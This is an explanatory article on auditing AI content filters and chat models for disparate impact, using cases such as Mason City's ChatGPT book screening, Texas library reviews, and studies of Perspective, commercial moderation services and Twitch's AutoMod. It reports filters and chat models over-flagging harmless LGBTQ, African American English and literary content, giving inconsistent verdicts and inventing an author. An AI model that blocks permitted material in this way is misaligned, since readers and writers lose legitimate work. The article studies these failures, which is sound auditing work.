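# Auditing AI Content Filters for Disparate Impact with Songs, Books and Films

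## What content filters do, and why auditors test them on songs, books and films

A content filter is any automated step that blocks, flags or removes material someone has judged unacceptable. Email providers and web forums had used simple filters for more than two decades when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Companies that build language models now run several filters at once, and some schools have begun using chat models to filter their libraries. Auditors test a filter by giving it material they chose in advance and recording what it does. Some use song lyrics, novels, television scripts and film plot summaries to find out whether the filter stops works tied to one group of people more often than comparable works tied to another.

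### Where filters act, and the main kinds

Developers use some filters to remove text from the web data they gather to train a model. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice because no error message appears when a novel is left out. Other filters run while people use the model, and may block a prompt before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. Streaming services, bookshops and school libraries also run their catalogues through filters to decide what to carry, label or hide.

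The crudest content filter is a blocklist, a list of words that trigger removal wherever they appear. It takes little computing power and anyone can inspect it, but it cannot distinguish a slur aimed at someone from the same slur quoted in a memoir. A toxicity classifier is a model that scores text for rudeness, hate or abuse. Developers first built these classifiers for online comments, and whoever runs one must choose the score above which it flags text. A moderation endpoint is a provider's service that returns flags and scores for text by category of harm, such as violence or sexual content. OpenAI runs a widely used one. A guardrail model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a language model trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe.

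Chat models also filter content themselves. They may refuse a request or add a warning to an answer, and they will usually give a verdict if someone asks whether a book is suitable for a school library. That verdict isn't based on a published threshold, and it can change with the wording of the question.

### False positives, confounds and disparate impact

Before calling a flag a mistake, an auditor needs a reference label, which is an outside judgement of whether a work should pass. An age rating could serve as this label. A false positive is a work that should pass but that the filter flags. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of works that should pass.

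Suppose an auditor gathers 100 novels with gay protagonists and 100 with straight ones, and that librarians consider all 200 suitable for sixteen-year-olds. The filter flags 20 of the novels with gay protagonists and 10 of the others. The false positive rates are 20% and 10%, and the disparity ratio, with the straight-protagonist novels as the comparison, is 2. The auditor then sorts the novels by whether they contain swearing:

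| | Gay protagonist | Straight protagonist |
|---|---|---|
| With swearing | 18 of 60 flagged (30%) | 6 of 20 flagged (30%) |
| Without swearing | 2 of 40 flagged (5%) | 4 of 80 flagged (5%) |
| All novels | 20 of 100 flagged (20%) | 10 of 100 flagged (10%) |

Among novels with swearing, the filter flags both groups at the same rate, and the same is true among novels without it. Swearing is a confound here, a feature that differs between the groups and also affects flagging, so its effect can be mistaken for a group effect. The invented numbers give no reason to think the filter reacts to the gay characters themselves.

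The gap still affects readers, who lose twice the share of novels with gay protagonists. This is called disparate impact, in which a rule that never mentions a group leaves it markedly worse off (the legal test is stricter than this everyday idea). To close the gap, an operator would have to ask whether swearing is a good reason to flag a novel at all.

### Mason City, Iowa

The best-known case of a chat model screening books began in May 2023, when Iowa's governor signed Senate File 496. The law allows only "age-appropriate" material in school libraries, a term it defines to exclude anything with "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act". The Mason City district had about 3,500 students, nine school libraries and hundreds of classroom collections, and its administrators did not think they could read everything before term began. *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books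 to Ban* (Pendharkar, 2023) reported that the assistant superintendent asked ChatGPT, for each of almost 50 titles, "Does [the book] contain a description of a sex act?" ChatGPT answered yes for 19 of them.

That assistant superintendent, Bridgette Exman, later described the process in an essay for The New York Times. Staff merged several lists of commonly challenged books, removed those challenged for reasons other than sex, kept the titles the district owned, and then asked ChatGPT about them. Each time ChatGPT answered yes, it added a caveat about the scene's literary value or context, but the statute made no exception for either. By her account, ChatGPT received only the titles, not the text, so its answers depended on what it had learned about each book in training.

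The district then checked the flagged books. According to The Inquirer's *Iowa schools will reverse ‘Friday Night Lights’ ban after backlash* (2023), staff could verify 13 of the 19 through Book Looks, a site where parents review books, and Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families. For the other six, they used detailed summaries to find the relevant chapters, or read the whole book. *Friday Night Lights*, *Killing Mr. Griffin* and *The Absolutely True Diary of a Part-Time Indian* went back on the shelves. The other 16 stayed off, including *Beloved*, *The Color Purple* and *The Handmaid's Tale*.

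The false positive rate is the share of books that should have passed but were flagged. By the law's standard, the three reinstated titles and the 30 or so that ChatGPT cleared should have passed, so the rate is about 9%. The 16% figure is instead the share of the 19 flags that were mistakes. The 9% rate assumes that ChatGPT cleared nothing it should have flagged, but the passage-by-passage checks Exman described covered only the flagged titles. It also depends on using the statute to decide which flags were correct. A librarian who asked whether *Beloved* suits a sixteen-year-old, rather than whether it contains a sex act, might well count its removal as a false positive too.

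The published numbers cannot show that ChatGPT was harder on Black women, although Toni Morrison, Alice Walker and Maya Angelou all had books among the 16. An opinion piece in The Intercept argued that the district had started from books campaigners already wanted removed, so much of the selection happened before anyone consulted ChatGPT. To test the model itself, an auditor would need to know what share of the Black authors' titles on the starting list ChatGPT flagged, and what share of the other titles. The test would be better if book challenges had not shaped the starting list.

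Exman argued that the district "used A.I. to try to keep books". More than 30 titles that staff had worried about stayed on the shelves. She wrote that other Iowa districts told teachers to remove every book with sexual content and any book they had not read or could not fully remember, and that a former student of hers, now teaching elsewhere in the state, had emptied three of her five bookcases. It seems right to judge a filter against what people would have done without it, but Exman's evidence about that is mostly anecdotal, and there was another option. Deborah Caldwell-Stone of the American Library Association told Pendharkar that the district should have followed its existing review policy and consulted librarians and educators. The superintendent answered that keeping a book that described a sex act would risk breaking the law, whatever a committee thought of it.

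Reporters soon found that ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent. When The Inquirer (2023) asked it the district's question about *Friday Night Lights*, it replied that the book had mature themes but no explicit sexual content. The district's screenshots showed that it had answered yes to the same prompt. Popular Science's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books* (2023) describes a broader re-test that asked whether any of the 19 removed books contained "explicit or sexual scenes". ChatGPT said four did, put six in a middle category for mature themes, and found little or no explicit content in the other nine. Because the magazine changed the question, the effect of the wording can't be separated from ordinary variation between runs. The newspaper's comparison is cleaner because it used the same prompt, but it covers only one book.

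The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, described a smaller check in *Iowa’s Book Ban Implementation Illustrates How New Tech Enables Bad Policy* (2023). Its staff asked ChatGPT about roughly ten commonly assigned books. ChatGPT answered that *To Kill a Mockingbird* did not include a sex act, which EPIC considered inaccurate because the plot centers on a sexual assault case. ChatGPT also invented an author for an existing book. Ten books are too few to estimate an error rate, and it is debatable whether Harper Lee's novel "describes" a sex act in the statute's sense. The invented author is a clearer error. All these tests date from August 2023, so they are a poor guide to the accuracy of current models.

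### Scanners for book challenges

Since then, both the people who challenge books and the districts that respond to them have started using AI tools. 404 Media's *‘BLOCKADE’* describes a program of that name, which turns a book file into a report that a parent can attach to a formal complaint. The program combines two kinds of filter. One is a script that lists roughly 300 words, each with a severity score that counts towards the book's total. The other is a model from OpenAI or xAI, with instructions that define "educational inappropriateness" as "content offensive to conservative values" and tell the model to add no explanation.

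The scored word list is a blocklist with weights, so a survivor's memoir can accumulate points as fast as pornography does. The chat model's verdict depends on its own interpretation of what offends conservative values, and without an explanation nobody can check how it reached that verdict. A competing product, NarraTrue, charges $5 for a file of page numbers and verbatim excerpts, which a reviewer can at least look up. Brooke Stephens, who runs the review site Rated Books and campaigns for removals in Utah, told her followers that AI "generally errs on the side of over-application". Such errors can spread beyond one district in Utah, where successful challenges in three school districts trigger a statewide ban.

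In Texas, school districts themselves use AI to screen library books. A state law, SB 13, has barred "indecent" and "profane" library materials since September 2025. ChatGPT flagged 57 books in the Pearland district, according to an Austin American-Statesman report excerpted in beSpacific's *Texas schools are using AI to screen library books*. New Braunfels, near San Antonio, has put or will put more than 3,000 books through AI review, and K-12 Dive counted about 1,500 that the district had removed, restricted or moved to older grades. Not all of those decisions can be attributed to the software. PEN America, which campaigns against book bans, relayed a local group's view that the district was targeting any book originally written for adults.

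A buyer may know little about how a filter works. The chief executive of Bookmarked, one of the district's suppliers, told K-12 Dive that the version then in use matched titles against other districts' ban lists, campaign groups' lists and online comment, and did not search the books' contents, though the company planned a version that would. A New Braunfels librarian had a different impression. She wrote in an email, which 404 Media obtained, that the tool seemed to flag a book "if it has any content at all", and to flag more each time staff ran it. If the chief executive is right, the tool passes on any existing disparity in who complains about which books, and an auditor who varied the text of a novel would find no effect.

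A case in England raises the different problem of establishing exactly what the AI did. Index on Censorship's *School book banning escalates in the UK* (2026) published a 193-line list of allegedly inappropriate titles from a school library in Greater Manchester. The reason listed for *Why I'm No Longer Talking to White People About Race* was "race, discrimination". The school acknowledged in a document that AI had generated the categorisation, but this does not establish that AI chose the books. The Mill's *Revealed* identified the school as the Lowry Academy in Salford. The academy denied banning books and said that, after an audit, it had removed only "a very small number".

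Iowa's law is also back in force. Federal judges had blocked parts of it, but an appeals court lifted the block in April 2026. The ACLU of Iowa, which is still suing over the law, describes the reinstated version as narrower. Jensen (2026), in *Iowa Lawmakers Hate Reading Books*, reports that districts have since removed very different sets of titles under the same law, with more than 210 removed in one Des Moines suburb. She guesses that some districts are probably using AI again.

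The Texas Tribune reported that Texas's lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, has pointed schools to a book list from the group Recover America. In *Debunking the Use of AI to Censor Library Collections*, Stroshane (2026) says the list has 2,266 books and is primarily AI-generated, though he offers no detailed evidence that AI generated it. He asked ChatGPT to summarise the educational merits of books on the list, and it listed merits even for those Patrick most objects to. But asking for a book's merits presupposes that it has some, much as asking about "dirty" books presupposes that they are dirty. The result is therefore weak evidence about the books themselves, though it is good evidence that a prompt's wording influences the verdict.

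### Published works as test material

In these episodes, people used filters but did not audit them in the sense above, since nobody assembled two comparable groups of works and counted the flags in each. The episodes still suggest why published works are useful for audits. A novel that has sat in school libraries for decades, or a song that radio stations play in the afternoon, already has considerable social acceptance, so if a filter blocks it, the block needs explaining. Anonymous forum comments have no such record of acceptance, and an auditor who uses them must usually pay people to judge each one.

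Many films, programmes and books also have an age rating or a review written for parents. Catalogues list each work's author, date and genre, so an auditor can compare one 1990s crime novel with another and doesn't have to guess the writer's race from spelling, as they might with a stranger's post. Other researchers can obtain the same works and repeat the test.

The main drawback is that published prose is unlike most messages to chatbots. It is edited, often long, and far more often about murder and adultery. A filter might treat novels by Black and white authors alike and still flag everyday messages in African American English more often than the same thoughts in standard spelling. Publishers, studios and record labels have also chosen whose work gets released, so the books and songs tied to a group are not a random sample of what its members say. Famous works can also distort the results.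 In 2023, ChatGPT would judge a book from its title, and a model that recognises Toni Morrison's *Beloved* may be responding to decades of argument about the novel as much as to its text.

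## What earlier audits of toxicity classifiers found

Auditors who test filters with songs and novels borrow most of their methods from earlier audits of toxicity classifiers, which used tweets, forum comments and invented sentences. Researchers repeatedly found that classifiers flagged harmless text because it mentioned a minority group or because the writer used a minority dialect. Their estimates of the size of the problem vary widely, and much of the variation comes from how each team chose its test text and decided who belonged to which group.

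### Identity words

Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, trained an early toxicity classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue about articles. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to statements such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the problem to the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but 0.5% of comments overall, so the classifier learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity.

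To measure the effect, the team wrote sentence templates with a blank for an identity term, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___". Filling the blanks from a list of about 50 terms produced 77,000 sentences, half toxic and half harmless. Every term appears in the same sentences, so if the false positive rate is higher for "gay" than for "Canadian", the term must be responsible. The team summarized the results by adding up the absolute differences between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate, so a classifier that treated every term alike would score zero.

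They then tried to repair the classifier by adding 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages containing the affected terms to its training data. They added enough at each text length to bring the share of toxic examples for each term into line with the rest of the data. As a control, they trained another version with 4,620 passages picked at random. The summed gaps fell by 29% with the chosen passages and rose by 5% with the random ones, so the improvement did not come just from having more data. Accuracy on ordinary comments hardly changed.

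Dixon and colleagues also distinguished a biased score from an unfair use of it. If a website deletes every comment above some score, people who write about being gay lose out. If moderators instead read the highest-scoring comments first and publish them after checking them, those people's comments may appear sooner. An auditor therefore needs to know what the operator does with a flag before calling the flag harmful.

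Template sentences are much simpler than most of what people write. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) instead used 1.8 million real comments from online forums. Crowd workers rated every comment for toxicity and, for 450,000 of them, also recorded which groups the comment mentioned. A human reader can recognize a reference to a group in a phrase like "same-sex marriage", which a list of identity terms would miss.

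About 8% of the real comments were toxic, but among those that mentioned gay or lesbian people, 28% were. Even a perfect classifier would flag the two sets at different rates, so raw flag rates can't reveal bias. The team instead used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmless comment scores lower than a randomly chosen toxic one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. They calculated it within each group, and then across groups in both directions. Comparing harmless comments about gay people with toxic comments about everyone else exposes false positives, while comparing toxic comments about gay people with harmless comments about everyone else exposes missed abuse.

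They used these measures to compare two versions of Perspective, Jigsaw's public scoring service. On template sentences, the original version had an AUC of 0.43 when harmless sentences containing "homosexual" were compared with toxic sentences about other groups, meaning the harmless sentence got the higher toxicity score more often than not. The later version, which Jigsaw built with the 2017 repair, had an AUC of 0.91. For "gay", the AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.84.

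On real comments of under 100 characters, the later version also did better for most groups. Across comments of all lengths, much less changed, partly because longer comments had already shown less bias and most of the training text Jigsaw added was short. Scores for comments about Black and Asian people did not improve, and Jigsaw had added no extra text for those groups. The added text seems to have helped mainly with the groups and comment lengths it covered. Good results on one-line sentences therefore give little assurance about how a classifier will score chapters of novels.

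The 2017 work also introduced "pinned AUC", a single figure calculated from comments about one group mixed with an equally large sample of all comments. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), the Jigsaw team reported that this figure is unreliable when groups differ in their share of toxic comments, as real groups often do. An auditor can avoid the problem by giving every group the same mix of toxic and harmless items, or by reporting the separate comparisons instead of a single figure.

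### African American English and biased labels

Jigsaw's work concerned text about a group, whereas two teams in 2019 looked at how classifiers treat the language a group uses. They studied African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not unique to them. In an example from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in the dialect, a score of 95%.

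Sap and colleagues suspected that bias came from the people who label the training data. They examined two widely used collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, which crowd workers had sorted into categories such as "offensive", "abusive" and "hateful". A separate model estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English. Before any classifier was trained, that estimate already had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

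The team then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that the crowd workers had not considered offensive, the first classifier flagged 46% of those in African American English and 9% of those in "white-aligned" English, meaning language typical of white users. This is a disparity ratio of about 5 relative to white-aligned tweets. The second classifier wrongly labeled 26% of tweets in African American English and 4.5% of white-aligned tweets as abusive, a ratio of nearly 6.

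These rates probably understate the problem, because the same crowd workers supplied the reference labels. If a worker marked a harmless tweet as offensive and the classifier flagged it too, the flag counts as correct. An audit that takes its reference labels from people who share the filter's bias will miss some of that bias. The same could happen with songs if whoever assigned the warning labels was stricter with rap than with country music.

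Sap and colleagues tested whether better instructions could improve the labels. They asked crowd workers to rate 1,351 tweets, with five workers per tweet in each version of the task. Some workers saw only the tweet, while others also saw its estimated dialect or its author's likely race. On a scale from 0 (no) to 1 (yes), workers who saw only the tweet gave those in African American English an average of 0.55 for whether anyone might find them offensive. Adding either the dialect or the likely race lowered the average to 0.44. When asked whether the tweets offended them personally, workers averaged 0.33 without the extra information and 0.25 when shown the likely race. Showing the dialect alone made no significant difference to those personal ratings.

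It's hard to know how much of this was a real change of mind. The team told workers in the instructions that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority writer uses them, which nearly told them how to answer. The team also acknowledged that workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and about three quarters of the workers were white. The experiment doesn't show that better instructions lead to a fairer filter, because the team didn't train a classifier on the new labels.

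Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, examined five labelled collections, including the two above. They trained a simple classifier on each and ran all five on ordinary tweets that had not been selected for abuse. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers flagged tweets in language associated with Black users significantly more often. The disparity remained even in a collection labelled by feminist and anti-racism activists, whom its creator had chosen for their expertise. The classifier trained on that collection labelled Black-associated tweets as sexist about twice as often, at 2.3% against 1.2%.

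A critic could reply that the groups simply use different words. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained a particular word. One was the spelling of the n-word that ends in "-a", which Black Americans often use among themselves without hostility. It appeared in 2.25% of the Black-associated tweets and 0.15% of the white-associated ones. For the classifier with the largest overall gap, the results were as follows (the "either" rows are sums of the published rates):

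| Tweets tested | Label given | Black-associated | White-associated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| All tweets | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| All tweets | Either | 22.2% | 8.4% |
| Only tweets with the word | Hate speech | 57.8% | 64.5% |
| Only tweets with the word | Offensive | 41.8% | 34.7% |
| Only tweets with the word | Either | 99.6% | 99.2% |

When every tweet contains the word, this classifier flags 99% of tweets from both groups, and white-associated tweets are somewhat more likely to get the harsher label. The similar flagging rates are not evidence of equal treatment, because two rates this close to 100% can't differ by much.

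The word can't explain most of the overall gap either. Davidson and colleagues also tested "bitch", which appeared in 1.7% of Black-associated tweets. Together the two words occur in fewer than 4% of those tweets, while the gap in the "either" row is about 14 percentage points. The team thought other abusive words and harmless features of the dialect each explained part of the remainder, but they did not examine which features the classifiers were reacting to. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) sorted one of the collections by topic. Two topics were especially common among abusive tweets, and one of them was strongly associated with African American English.

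### Guessing who wrote a text

Twitter profiles don't normally state a user's race, so both 2019 teams relied on a model that Su Lin Blodgett and two co-authors had published in 2016. Blodgett's team collected tweets with locations and looked up the racial makeup of each neighbourhood in the US census. The model learned from this data which words were typical of areas with many Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents. It estimates how much of a new tweet's language belongs to each category. Davidson and colleagues kept users whose tweets averaged at least 80% in the Black or the white category, which left 1.1 million tweets in the Black set and 14.5 million in the white set.

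This method can put people in the wrong group, because many Black Americans don't tweet in the dialect and some people who do are not Black. These mistakes tend to shrink the measured gap. Suppose a filter flags 20% of posts by Black writers and 10% of posts by white writers. If a fifth of each sample really belongs to the other group, the auditor will measure 18% and 12%, and the disparity ratio will fall from 2 to 1.5.

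Another error could instead exaggerate the gap. The model picks out Black-associated tweets by their words, and classifiers may penalise some of those same words. The selected tweets would then contain more penalised words than Black users' tweets in general. Davidson and colleagues listed this among their limitations. They also pointed out that the 80% rule may drop people who often switch between dialects.

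Sap and colleagues compared results by estimated dialect with results by stated race, using tweets from 4,132 people who had given their race in a survey. One of their classifiers gave tweets in African American English an average 39% probability of being offensive, compared with 19% for tweets in white-aligned English. When they sorted tweets by stated race instead, the averages were 20% for Black users and 13.5% for white users, so the ratio fell from about 2.1 to 1.5. The correlation between estimated dialect and stated race was only 0.21.

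Both ratios are informative, since the larger covers tweets written in a recognisable dialect and the smaller covers everything Black users tweet. An auditor of songs or novels can usually look up who the author is, but still has to decide whether the audit is about Black authors or about African American English.

### Reclaimed words and functional tests

Some slurs, such as "queer", have become friendly or proud words among the people they once targeted. Linguists have described "mock impoliteness", the playful insults that help some LGBTQ people cope with hostility. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used tweets by drag queens to examine how toxicity classifiers handle such talk. They found that Perspective systematically over-flagged LGBTQ communities, according to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025).

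A classifier that receives only text has no information about who is speaking, and it isn't obvious how it should use that information if it had it. Davidson and colleagues asked how a platform should treat the n-word when a white user applies it to a Black user, and they had no general answer. A song's performer is publicly known, but a filter that receives only the lyrics has no more information about the speaker than it would with an anonymous tweet.

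A single accuracy figure can hide this kind of failure. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier research and interviewed people from civil society groups to choose 29 abilities to test, then wrote short test cases for each. Some cases express hate, for example through a slur. Others use similar vocabulary harmlessly, as when someone reclaims a slur or quotes an insult to condemn it (counter-speech). If a classifier flags both the hateful case and the harmless one, it is probably reacting to the word alone.

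The team tested research models and two commercial ones and found serious weaknesses. Perspective had fewer problems than the research models but still struggled with counter-speech, negated statements and reclaimed slurs. It only occasionally over-flagged text about particular groups, with no consistent pattern. Counter-speech is probably the most relevant of these tests for libraries, since a novel about racism is likely to quote a lot of racist abuse.

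*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages but left out reclaimed slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. Someone auditing songs in another language can't just translate an English list of reclaimed slurs, and would have to ask speakers which ones people have reclaimed.

### Commercial services in 2024

Hartmann and colleagues ran the broadest of these audits between March and August 2024, sending about five million queries to five commercial services. They used four labelled datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless items. Three of them show how much the results depend on the text. Civil Comments contains fairly long reader comments, HateXplain contains short posts with openly hateful language, and ToxiGen contains machine-written statements that mostly insult groups without using slurs. In each cell below, the first figure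 is the share of harmless items that the service flagged, and the second is the share of hateful items that it missed.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
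| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

Perspective's false positive rate ranges from 1% to 42% depending on the kind of text, so an auditor can't use a rate published for one kind as the baseline for another. Rates also differ between services on the same text. Perspective wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless ToxiGen statements, while Google wrongly flagged 39%. Perspective's good result on Civil Comments may be partly due to familiarity, since Jigsaw had itself published comments of this kind.

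Google's service classed 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people as toxic, including at least 185 of the 200 that were harmless. Hartmann and colleagues also swapped identity words in otherwise identical sentences. Terms for LGBTQ people raised the hate score at all five services. The word "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, while "LGBTQ+" raised it by 0.05. Terms for Latino people often lowered the score slightly.

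Seven years after Jigsaw described its repair, the problem with "gay" persisted, though Perspective seems to have kept some of the benefit. When two of the researchers read a sample of each service's false positives, they attributed 6% of Perspective's to a neutral mention of a group, compared with 15% to 27% for the other services. Perspective was still free to use in 2024, and many academics were using its scores in place of human judgement, so any remaining bias could end up in their findings.

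In the same reading exercise, the two researchers found mistakes in the datasets. They judged that 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives and 10% of OpenAI's were hateful after all, and were unsure about a further 11% and 13%, respectively. Their agreement was good but far from perfect. If a tenth of the apparent mistakes may be labeling errors, a small gap between two groups could come from the labels as easily as from the filter.

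*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) tested OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Perspective, Google's service and Clarifai, and found OpenAI's the least fair and Google's the fairest. These results seem at first to contradict those of Hartmann and colleagues, who found OpenAI the least biased in their word swaps and Google the least accurate overall.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each team measured. One of Achara and Chhabra's main measures was demographic parity, which compares how often a filter flags comments about each group, regardless of whether the comments are toxic. They drew most of their comments from Jigsaw's 2019 collection, in which 28% of comments about gay or lesbian people were toxic, against 23% of those about heterosexual people. An accurate filter would show a gap on those comments, while one that flags a large share of everything can show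 almost none. Achara and Chhabra found that Google's filter flagged more than the others. Their baseline, which labels comments at random, scored very well on fairness.

Their other measure first sorted comments by how favourably they spoke of the group, and OpenAI did worst on that too. Another model did the sorting, so its errors can affect the result. All four services did worst on comments about sexual orientation, which is consistent with the other audits. The team flagged comments that scored above 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.7 improved fairness in some cases and worsened it in others, so an auditor who reports only one threshold may be reporting a result that another would reverse.

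### Twitch's chat filter

Commercial services return scores, but users of a platform only see whether their message appears. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) worked under this limit in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, an audit of AutoMod, the chat filter that the live-streaming site Twitch offers its streamers. They sent more than 107,000 comments from four datasets through private channels, mostly in December 2024 and January 2025. At its strictest setting, AutoMod blocked 22% of the hateful messages and 16% of the harmless ones. On two datasets of hate expressed without slurs, it caught only 6% to 7%.

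To test what triggered AutoMod, the team took 110 hateful posts that it had let through, none of which contained a slur, and replaced each group's neutral name with a slur. AutoMod then blocked all 110. Adding a slur was enough to get these posts blocked, but the jump from 0% to 100% exaggerates how much slurs matter in ordinary chat, because the team had picked posts that AutoMod missed.

Twitch's rules allow sensitive words when someone clearly uses them in an empowering way, so the team also tested harmless uses. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write educational or empowering statements around 20 sensitive phrases. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the statements at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest.

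Some messages never reached AutoMod. They appeared neither in the chat nor in AutoMod's reports, and the team suspects that a site-wide blocklist had removed them. This happened to 55% of the hateful messages about sex, sexuality and gender, but to under 2% of the misogynistic ones. An auditor who looked only at AutoMod's reports would have misjudged how Twitch treats the two subjects.

The false positive rates varied as much as they had for the commercial services. At its strictest setting, AutoMod blocked about 2% of the harmless statements in ToxiGen but 98.5% of the harmless statements the team had built around sensitive phrases. A rap album or a memoir of growing up gay in a hostile town may well contain many of those phrases, so the 2% rate on ToxiGen would be a poor guide to how AutoMod would treat such works.

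## Choosing the works, the groups and the standard for what should pass

A filter's error rate depends heavily on the test material, as Shukla and colleagues found with Twitch. An auditor using songs, books or films must choose a list to draw works from, a way to assign works to groups, and a standard for which works should pass. Each choice can, before any filter runs, create or hide a gap between groups.

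Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues give the most detailed example in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024, revised 2025). They ran film plots and television synopses, along with older collections of comments and tweets, through five services: OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Perspective, Google's moderation service, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. They compared nine groups defined by gender, race, religion, sexual orientation and disability.

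### Where the works come from

For their sampling frame, the list from which a sample is drawn, Proebsting and colleagues used the 10,000 most popular television shows and films on The Movie Database (TMDB) in summer 2024, and kept only English-language titles released in the United States. They took film plots from Wikipedia, and episode synopses for each show's first season from TMDB, Wikipedia and IMDb.

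A popularity list suits an auditor who wants to know what a filter would keep from large audiences, but it favours widely distributed works and changes over time. Hip-hop's share of songs in Spotify's top 50 fell during the 2020s, to about 25% in 2026, according to Consequence's *Explicit Music Is on a Rapid Decline*. An auditor who tested the chart in 2018 and again in 2026 might find fewer flagged songs the second time even if the filter hadn't changed.

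A catalogue can be even more lopsided. *Recommending Appropriate Lyrics to Youngsters* (Heijne, 2024) checked 37,993 songs from Genius, a lyrics site that focuses on rap, against a list of swear words. Of these, 30,050 were tagged as rap and 164 as country. At least one listed word appeared in 88% of the rap songs, 66% of R&B, 35% of pop, 27% of rock and 23% of country.

A swear word appears in 74% of the catalogue when each song is counted once per tag, but in 48% when the five genres are weighted equally. An auditor who divided rap's flag rate by the rate for the whole catalogue would mostly be comparing rap with itself. The country songs aren't typical of country either, since 100 of the 164 are also tagged as pop.

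Lists of challenged or prize-winning books reflect the motives of the people who chose the books. Suppose campaigners challenge white authors' novels only for sex scenes, but challenge Black authors' novels for depicting racism as well. The Black authors' books on the list will then contain less sex on average, and a filter that flags sex will look lenient towards them. A prize list could mislead in the other direction if juries mostly honoured Black authors for novels about slavery and white authors for novels on any subject. Anyone who tests a filter on books that schools have restricted therefore needs to know why the schools restricted them.

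### What ties a work to a group

An auditor can assign a work to a group by its author, characters, subject, genre or dialect, but these criteria often put the same work in different groups. *Giovanni's Room*, by the Black novelist James Baldwin, has white main characters. Using rap as a stand-in for Black musicians would include Eminem and leave out Charley Pride, a Black country singer. An auditor can use author labels to see whose careers a filter might harm and subject labels to see which stories readers might lose.

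Proebsting and colleagues labelled films mainly by subject, using categories that volunteers had already assigned. Wikipedia, for instance, tells its editors not to put every film made by or starring African Americans in the category "African-American films". The team argued that a film editors choose for such a category probably matters to the group. But films about race are more likely to contain racist abuse and violence than other films with Black casts, so a gap measured on them may not apply to Black filmmakers in general.

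Wikipedia has few categories for majority groups, so the team had to improvise some of the labels:

| Group | Films | How a film got the label |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 330 | Categories for films about kings, princes, brothers, and fathers and their children, plus a list from Reddit |
| Women | 2,417 | Passes the Bechdel test: two named women talk to each other about something other than a man |
| White | 239 | Set in a European country and not labelled non-white |
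| Non-white | 1,000 | Categories such as African-American, Mexican and Chinese films |
| Straight | 383 | American romantic comedies that are on none of the LGBT lists |
| LGBT | 351 | LGBT-related categories and lists |
| Christian | 213 | Films about Christianity, and a list of Christian films |
| Non-Christian | 183 | Films about Islam, Judaism, Buddhism and other religions, and about Satanism and Voodoo |
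| Disability | 439 | Films about physical disability, autism, mental illness and related subjects |

The opposing groups are poorly matched. Every film labelled straight is a romantic comedy, a fairly mild genre, while the LGBT films can be of any genre. The women's label covers films of all sorts, whereas many of the men's films are about royal families. Because the non-Christian label mixes films about Islam with films about Satanism, a high flag rate for that group can't be read as a finding about Muslims.

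People had already labelled most of the online comments by group, but the team labelled the tweets, the posts from a white supremacist forum and a test set from OpenAI by searching for words associated with each group. The words for men included "father", "king", "dick" and "prick". Labels based on obscene words like these last two can pick out texts that a filter would flag for obscenity anyway. The dialect estimates in the tweet audits carry the same risk.

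The team checked the word lists against the human labels on the comments, and the two agreed on 93% to 99.8% of comments, depending on the group. The highest figure, for straight people, means little because only 1,428 of the 445,293 comments concerned them. A program that never applied that label would have been right 99.7% of the time. The check didn't cover the film categories.

### Deciding what should pass

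Proebsting and colleagues used age ratings as reference labels. Under the label PG-ok, a film should pass if it is rated G or PG, and a television episode should pass if it is rated TV-PG or milder. Under PG-13-ok, films rated PG-13 and episodes rated TV-14 should also pass. They used PG-13-ok for their main results, partly because the AI services require users to be at least 13. They excluded unrated works and works released before the relevant ratings existed.

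Age ratings can serve as reference labels for texts a filter should pass, but not for texts it should flag. If a film is suitable for a thirteen-year-old, a summary of its plot almost certainly is too, but the summary of an R-rated film may be just as harmless.

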